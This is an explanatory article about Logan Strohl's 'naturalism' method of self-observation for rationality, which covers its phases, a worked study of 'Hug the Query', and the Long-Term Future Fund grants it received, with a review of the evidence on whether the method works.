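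Strohl acknowledged that electromagnetism would be much easier to study with the naturalist method than a habit of thought, because it is "far less entangled with the tools you are using to study it." They had recommended that beginners study newts for much the same reason. The 2023 sequence is about training rationality, so most of its examples are of the harder kind, in which mistakes are least likely to be noticed.

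### Getting your eyes on

The second phase takes its name from hunting morels. A hunter who finds the first mushroom squats down and watches it for a full minute before picking it. The others are then easier to see.

The equivalent for experiences is "phenomenological photography". When the chosen experience occurs, the person slows down and takes in everything they are aware of, relevant or not, much as a camera pointed at a squirrel also records the bark. They write it down then or later that day. After a few days, one reader was getting good at noticing the experience happen but still had no detailed sense of everything else that was going on.

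The target must be something that happens in the observer and lasts less than about five seconds. Another person's frustration doesn't qualify, but the sight of their furrowed brow does. Vague targets also fail. Strohl once planned to watch for "a thing I did with my mind" to prepare for an approaching sensation, and in three days never tapped their leg to mark noticing it. They then thought of how they shift their weight before each step in a dance video game, and changed the target to "tensing up and getting ready".

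Strohl had already published a demonstration study, *Investigating Fabrication* (2021), about what Sabien called fabricated options: choices that seem available but are not. Strohl suspected that the word "just" often accompanies them, as in "Why can't we all just get along?" After taking one snapshot on the way to an appointment, Strohl thought for days about the downsides of "just being fine". They then caught themselves resenting the weather for being warm, as if it could obviously have been cool, and planning to stay up late and also be well rested. Sabien had named the mistake, and the study added a cue for catching it in progress and a question to ask then: what downside am I leaving out? This insight is also easier to check against the outside world than the one about courage, since anyone who stays up late will find out in the morning whether they are well rested.

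People in this phase often begin to doubt that their subject exists. Strohl considers this an excellent sign, because someone whose concepts were badly wrong should be confused when they first look past them. But someone looking for a thing that doesn't exist will also be confused, and Strohl advises both to keep looking.

### Collection

The person now tries to catch every instance of the experience. In *Naturalist Collection*, Strohl turns this into a game in which the person counts each day's catches, on a knitting counter or in a tiny notebook, and tries to beat their high score. At first people recognise the experience only when they think back over the day, and these late catches still count. With practice they recognise it moments afterwards, then while it is happening, and finally just before it begins.

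Alongside the tally, Strohl uses loops of predicting, observing and updating. For example, a person might imagine in detail how it would feel to run a finger over the back of their hand, then do it and compare. The student does the same with the fulcrum experience. This is the closest the procedure comes to a test, since the prediction can be wrong, although Strohl notes that it isn't always clear whether the experience observed is the one predicted.

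Base-rate neglect is the error of judging by how well the details fit while ignoring how common each possibility is. Strohl suspects that their own base-rate neglect feels like "diving into the fitting-together-ness of characteristics". On reading this, one commenter realised they had no idea what base-rate neglect feels like. Base-rate problems have right answers, so an outside check is possible. A student could work through twenty problems and see whether the diving sensation comes with the wrong answers.

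When daily life is too busy for observation, Strohl builds a "toy", a low-stakes situation that reliably produces the experience being studied. To study how they held themselves back in conversation, Strohl arranged for a friend to stop mid-explanation whenever Strohl said "pause".

Keeping score could reward people for having more of something they want less of, such as blinding anger. Strohl says this rarely happens and thinks the earlier phases protect against it, but calls their own evidence "small and heavily biased toward people who want to study naturalism with me." The game also leads people to seek out the experience, which distorts estimates of how often it occurs. Strohl accepts this distortion in exchange for faster learning. A tally that levels off may mean that the person catches every instance or only that they have stopped improving.

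### Experimentation

Many successful studies end with collection, because seeing the problem clearly has already resolved it. People who still want to know how else they could behave go on to experimentation.

Strohl leaves experimentation until last for two reasons. Someone who can't feel the experience coming doesn't know which moment to change, and can only try things at random and hope one works. Someone with the wrong concept will also design, run and interpret every experiment in terms of it.

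Strohl tended to agree to people's proposals when overwhelmed. By this phase they could recognise the sequence: a mental flailing, a roar like white noise, a feeling of drifting, and then saying "yes". They listed a dozen other things they could do, including saying "Beep!", doing a handstand and finding three blue objects, and chose to ask for a minute to think and then count their fingers. The new action only has to interrupt the usual sequence so that there is something new to observe, even if it improves nothing. The danger in this phase is impatience, because a person who can finally change things may start forcing the outcome they want and stop learning.

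A reader objected that ordinary problem-solvers do start with observation, and that they experiment because observation is poor at revealing causes. Another replied that people usually observe once, badly, and then keep seeing their first impression. That is probably true of most people, but it doesn't answer the objection about causes. People still have to guess how a thing happens, although Strohl writes that they don't "when you can watch every detail as it unfolds." They can see that flailing comes before drifting, but they have to intervene to find out whether the flailing matters. Anyone who stops at collection will have tried no intervention except tapping their leg.

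### Time to be bored

Strohl describes five aids in *Support Structures for Naturalist Study*: undirected time, field work in ordinary life, field notes, lab work, which can involve toys, and analysis, which means going back over one's notes. Strohl considers only the first two essential, and advises beginners to start very small, by taking quiet walks and tapping their leg.

The boredom assignment in *The Importance Of Being Bored* is meant to give students undirected time. Students only have to make boredom possible, perhaps by walking without headphones or keeping their phone in a bag on the train. Strohl observed that when people stop directing their own minds, they usually let a video, a podcast or small talk do it instead. A mind left alone wanders, and the more places it wanders to, the more angles the person has on whatever they are studying.

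One reader doubted that this works for everyone. They didn't have "shower thoughts" about their work, and taking a break from a hard problem had never helped them solve it, though they wondered whether their attention already wandered all day. Strohl advises persisting through restlessness but stopping if the experience is closer to "panic and agony".

Strohl also reviews each day's experience in the evening, and compares this to how a spider sees a scene one dot at a time. One day's notes mean little, but after some weeks the notes may show a pattern. Other people can help by trading notes or by forming an "adventuring party" to study the same topic. A companion may ask a question the observer hasn't thought of. But Strohl warns against promising to share every note, because observers may then begin to filter what they observe.

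### Hugging the query

The eight parts of *The Sense Of Physical Necessity* (2024) follow one study through all four phases. The subject is "Hug the Query", an essay in which Yudkowsky advises people to prefer the evidence that bears most directly on the question. For example, someone who can follow the Wright brothers' calculations has little need for Lord Kelvin's opinion that their plane won't fly. Strohl already understood the advice and wanted to know what leads a person to behave this way without being told to.

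Strohl's opening story was "I leave behind distraction when I look toward what is crucial", so they began by studying distraction. They attempted a puzzle about a steam locomotive from the book *Thinking Physics*, watching for moments when their mind strayed, and kept notes for about two weeks. Most of the time they couldn't tell whether they were distracted.

Next Strohl tried the opposite, concentration. They stared at a candle for an hour and found that pushing stray thoughts away was like holding a beach ball underwater. Then they concentrated on a textbook of real analysis, the theory behind calculus, and on the second day disliked a definition so much that they spent the whole hour writing their own. Strohl found all this interesting but couldn't tell whether it mattered. They later admitted that they had chosen concentration partly because they felt pressure to do something legible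 to the readers who would be watching.

These detours led Strohl to correct the 2023 instructions. A concept such as "distraction" can lead you to an experience you can observe directly, as a map can lead you to a pond. But the aim is to find something within that experience, like a newt in the pond, that you may not yet know exists.

Strohl moved on to "crucial" and began to make progress. Glancing at the textbook, they had a sense that "things turn on this". Later, on reading about students who mix up the two halves of an if-then statement, they stopped explaining their reaction and just recorded the sensations. They still gave up in despair at one point. After another round, on "closeness to the issue", they settled on a sensation they named "chest luster" as the fulcrum experience. During collection, they dropped the concepts and watched only for that sensation. Eventually they could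 feel it coming in four steps, which they called gathering, focusing, aiming and releasing.

By then Strohl thought Yudkowsky had solved the wrong problem. Advice against distraction assumes that people can already sense how close they are to the issue, and Strohl had not been aware of this sense. Strohl now identified it as a sense of physical necessity, the feeling of watching a cat knock a glass off a shelf and knowing that the water will land on the keyboard. Strohl concluded that someone who has that feeling about a thing they care about needs no further effort to stay on the subject.

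Experimentation took a single session, while Strohl was reading about type theory, a branch of logic. They recited a stanza of poetry three times when they felt the luster coming, and each time they lost track of the mathematics and had to recover it. They also made three attempts to broaden their attention without moving its centre. On the first, they couldn't go on writing, and their note broke off at "And we". On the second, they read on calmly but took in almost nothing. The third was like daydreaming about mathematics, which they thought might sometimes be useful. The unfinished note is good evidence that broadening had an effect, since it doesn't depend on Strohl's description of a feeling.

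Strohl reported hugging the query automatically before experimenting at all. They expected to revise their account of why, which they called "askew, or incomplete, or some-other-how flawed", but stood by the broad outline. The feeling itself is the weak point, because people can feel that the parts of a mechanism click together even when they have one of the parts wrong. The physicist Kelvin may well have had an equally strong sense that flight was impossible, and the stove that Strohl imagined in 2016 seemed to work although it would have boiled the pot dry.

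## Courses, grants and evidence of usefulness

Strohl's studies of their own mind can't show whether naturalism works for anyone else. In May and June 2021, Strohl made an early public attempt to find out by running an online nature course for about two dozen people. In *Announcing "Original Seeing With a Focus On Life"*, Strohl wrote that they had wanted to help people connect with nature, to learn how to run month-long online courses for more than a dozen people, and to test some hunches about their rationality material.

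One of the main hunches was that anyone who completed the course could study their own mind, "or just about anything else", as a naturalist studies nature, with no further guidance. This is an ambitious prediction, because it means that people who practise on living things will also learn a skill nobody has taught them. Strohl wrote that July that they obviously needed more data but that "the preliminary feedback looks promising." Strohl didn't say what the feedback was, or how many people had gone on to study their own minds. Feedback from the first few weeks is also weak evidence of what people can still do a year later.

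Strohl then put a free solo version online, thanks largely to money from the Long-Term Future Fund, and wrote that they knew of no better resource for learning original seeing. By February 2022 they described it more modestly, as "a sort of proto-naturalism introductory course", and their curriculum as "sometimes effective". In 2023 they recommended the course as preparation for a three-month program with a teacher, which students wouldn't need if the strong form of the hunch were right.

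### Exercises for readers

While the course was running, Strohl published *How To Get Poetry (Part 2)*, an exercise that gives some idea of how they teach. It is for people who read poems mainly for their literal meaning. Strohl takes two short stanzas by W. S. Merwin, works through the first and leaves the second for the reader. To get away from the usual way of reading, they ask odd questions about each line, such as what sort of boat it would be. Strohl's answer for "Years from now" was a tall, thin boat in search of the edge of the Earth.

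Next, the reader remembers a time when they felt open and vulnerable, identifies the exact sensations by which they knew it, and tries to read the poem in that state. Strohl remembered letting a caterpillar they thought might bite climb onto their hand. As with the raindrop in 2014, readers are trying to find a specific sensation they can recognise later. But they can judge whether they have found the right state only by whether it feels right.

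*Why Is History So Boring?*, posted that October, applies the same close attention to a more practical problem. Strohl read a sentence about a sarcophagus lid at Palenque and wrote down their reaction to each phrase. The date "1958" felt like hitting a buried rock while digging a hole for a rosemary plant. They then looked up an unfamiliar word in a dictionary and read a line from a novel, and compared the three experiences. They had set their own thoughts aside and let images come while reading the novel, but had gone to the dictionary looking for something to fill a gap.

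Strohl concluded that they had been reading history books like novels, when they should have been using them like dictionaries, to answer questions. They now advise filling a sheet of paper with questions, or spending at least five minutes trying, before reading past the title or first paragraph. Study guides have given similar advice since the 1940s, and Strohl had discovered it only in the previous three days. Still, Strohl arrived at the advice by watching their own reactions, and other people can test it. A teacher could have half a class write questions first and see which half remembers more a week later.

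### Three grants

The Long-Term Future Fund has given Strohl $240,000 in three equal grants. It paid out the first in April 2021, in a round of 27 grants worth about $1.65 million. It approved the second in May 2022 (Long-Term Future Fund, 2023), and the third, a one-year stipend, dates from January 2024 (Long-Term Future Fund, 2024).

Only the first grant came with a published argument for it. Oliver Habryka, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund who also leads the team that runs LessWrong, wrote it for the fund's May 2021 report. He was concerned with AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He considered the field pre-paradigmatic, meaning that it hasn't agreed on its basic concepts and methods. In his experience, people working on alignment often found its open problems far too big and ill-defined to make progress on.

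Habryka thought many established fields had faced the same difficulty early on. He considered it a key bottleneck, much more serious than a shortage of people. New researchers were struggling to find anything to contribute, and most people in the field had trouble using one another's work.

Habryka was more optimistic about Strohl's project than he would usually have been because it seemed to descend from Gendlin's Focusing. Many researchers had told him that Focusing was useful to them, and it was one of the two individual thinking techniques they most often called the most useful, along with making rough numerical estimates. He had worked a little with Strohl at workshops, where their thinking impressed him, and he had found many of their blog posts valuable.

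Even so, Habryka warned that the project was "very high-variance" and would quite probably not produce much value. He recommended it because it had at least some chance of helping a substantial number of future alignment researchers in a way that few other projects could. That is a reasonable way to fund speculative work, but Focusing's popularity is weak evidence for the value of naturalism. Habryka had evidence that researchers valued Focusing, not that it had improved their research, and naturalism might not share whatever made Focusing popular. In the same round, the fund gave the alignment researcher John Wentworth $35,000 to test an empirical claim that could turn out to be false, while Strohl's grant had no comparable test.

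Habryka liked Strohl's plan to work closely with a few interested researchers on practical problems instead of writing "long blog posts full of theory". Strohl's first big publication after the grant was *Intro to Naturalism*, a series of eight abstract essays. Strohl later said they had written the essays mostly for themselves and published them because there was a reasonable limit to their funders' patience.

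The stated purpose of the grants also changed. In 2021 it was to help people make progress in fields without settled theories. In 2022 it was to develop a branch of rationality, and in 2024 it was to produce materials demonstrating a procedure for "advancing the art of rationality". The 2024 entry mentions alignment only as an example of the problems this work might help people tackle. Applicants usually write these descriptions and the fund's managers occasionally change them, so it is unclear whether Strohl or the fund made the connection to alignment.

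The Long-Term Future Fund's two further grants to Strohl are some evidence that it was satisfied. In the eleven months that included the third grant, it accepted 24% of the applications that passed its initial screening. But the fund also said it leans towards approval when one manager is very excited and the others are more neutral, because it is looking for rare, large successes, so a grant may reflect one person's enthusiasm. In the same report, the fund described the results of several other grants, but not of Strohl's.

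### What would count as success

After the fund published its 2021 report, a commenter asked Habryka whether the project had similar goals to Leverage Research, a controversial organisation with its own theory of the mind, called Connection Theory. The commenter expected the methods to differ. Habryka replied that he hadn't been very excited about Leverage's work and wouldn't want to support more of it, mostly because of its methods. He said Leverage had been very inward-looking, and he preferred people who develop techniques by trying to be useful outside their own organisation. Leverage had also made many assumptions about how the mind works that seemed wrong to him. Strohl made fewer such assumptions and struck him as much less insular.

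The same commenter asked how to tell whether the grant had gone well. Habryka said work at such an early stage was hard to evaluate. He would look at whether the people working with Strohl seemed to benefit, and whether they later called the program a major influence on their research practices or careers. In the long run he hoped some of Strohl's ideas would get "into the groundwater", as Focusing had among alignment researchers. He had also told Strohl what might convince others at the fund that the grant was a good idea, which suggests that not all of them were convinced.

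These are mostly measures of influence. A technique can spread because people enjoy it or because someone they respect teaches it, and a researcher can sincerely say it changed their career even if their research hasn't improved. Habryka also intended to try Strohl's material on his own research problems, and perhaps to have colleagues try it and argue about which parts worked. That is a better check, because someone can like the technique and still fail to solve the problem. He doesn't appear to have published the outcome.

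Strohl has been cautious about naturalism's use in alignment research. In their review of *Intro to Naturalism*, they called their belief in it an "intuition that's even a little gears-y", meaning that they had some idea of how it would work, but they didn't explain it. They imagined people testing and adapting the method in fields as different as alignment, metallurgy and computational ethnomusicology. But they described themselves as a "rationality developer" and said they best understood the version for investigating human thinking. They expected to keep to that unless somebody gave them a lot of money and perhaps found them a cofounder with complementary skills.

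Naturalism could help an alignment researcher who keeps using a concept that doesn't fit the problem, because they might notice the misfit sooner. It would probably help a researcher stuck on hard mathematics much less. Habryka's case for the grant depends on ill-fitting concepts being a common difficulty, which he believed from conversations with researchers.

### Participants and readers

Habryka reported "a substantial number of highly positive references" for Strohl, some from people who knew Strohl's work at CFAR and others from early participants in the naturalism program. He didn't quote any, and people who give references usually think well of the applicant. Strohl's students have published few accounts of their experience, so most of the public response comes from people who had only read the essays.

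One such reader, rpglover64, wrote in *rpglover64's Shortform* that they hadn't taken the course and were "almost certainly" doing some stumbling version of their own. They agreed that observing nature is a good way to avoid fooling oneself, but preferred to have a clear marker of success. Their example was trying to give a damaged corner of a wall a crisp edge while the spackle kept tearing out. Someone repairing a wall can see whether the edge is crisp regardless of how insightful they feel, but most naturalist studies have no such marker.

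Votes on LessWrong measure how much readers liked the essays. On LessWrong's page about naturalism, the opening essay of the first sequence has 193 points and 23 comments, while *Naturalist Experimentation*, on the last phase of the method, has 62 points and 14 comments. Opening essays usually attract more readers, which may explain the difference. The votes don't measure how many people tried the method or gave it up.

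LessWrong's moderators also curated the whole first sequence, meaning they chose to recommend it to readers. The moderator who announced this thought it contained "a quite core part of rationality" and that anyone who wanted to improve should try it, but hadn't yet had time to try it themselves. Habryka leads the team behind the site, so the curation and the grants aren't entirely independent endorsements.

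Another reviewer praised the sequence for welcoming people who aren't the systematic, less socially minded type that LessWrong tends to attract. One reader thought they spent too much time refining plans and too little exploring. They hoped to use the method and report back in a few months, but thought they would very likely fall back into old habits. These comments are good evidence that the essays appeal to people and that some readers recognise a fault of their own in them, but they don't report any results from using the method.

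The best-documented studies are Strohl's own, and Strohl may not be a typical user. When a reader asked how Strohl made space for practising naturalism, Strohl warned that the answer might be nonsense, then said they did it mostly by having different intellectual priorities from most adults. Someone with a job and little interest in watching their own mind might get much less from the same instructions.

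A few small signs suggest that Strohl's ideas have spread. The LessWrong editor who described naturalism on the site's page for it said they called the method "Logan-style Naturalism" in casual conversation. In its plans for the workshops it resumed in 2025, CFAR said it wanted quick techniques to coexist with "tortoise skills" and slow self-observation. Strohl had used the phrase "tortoise skills" years before naturalism, but that isn't enough to show that CFAR got the idea from Strohl.

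CFAR has the same problem of evidence on a larger scale. Nearly two thousand people had attended its events by 2020, and in 2025 it was still asking readers what data to collect about its effects. It also worried that people who tinker with their minds at a workshop get too few checks from the physical world. By contrast, people experimenting with their identity at the Burning Man festival may also have to repair an electronic sculpture in the desert without spare parts, and they can see whether the repair worked.

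Nobody appears to have run a controlled test of naturalism, and no alignment researcher appears to have publicly credited it with a particular result. Someone could test it by randomly assigning volunteers to start learning the method now or in three months, then giving everyone tasks with known answers. Because both groups would be volunteers, enthusiasm for the method couldn't explain a difference between them. With only two dozen people, as in the 2021 course, the trial could detect only a large effect.

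### The planned guide

In their review of *Intro to Naturalism*, Strohl compared the sequence to a sextant, which helps a sailor stay on course for Madagascar but isn't a boat or even a map. The sequence was the first part of a four-part plan. The second, *The Nuts and Bolts of Naturalism*, gave instructions, and the third, *Naturalism In Practice*, was to be a series of real studies on a range of topics.

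Strohl labelled the fourth part "THE ACTUAL GOAL". It would combine the other three into a comprehensive practical guide, perhaps a book. At the time it had no title or funding, and Strohl thought they might need to spend a while teaching and collaborating first. One reader was excited about the idea of a naturalism book.

By then Strohl had completed the first two parts and was writing up the study of "Hug the Query" for the third. They published that study in 2024, the year of the third grant, which was for demonstration materials of this kind. The guide doesn't appear to have come out by January 2026.
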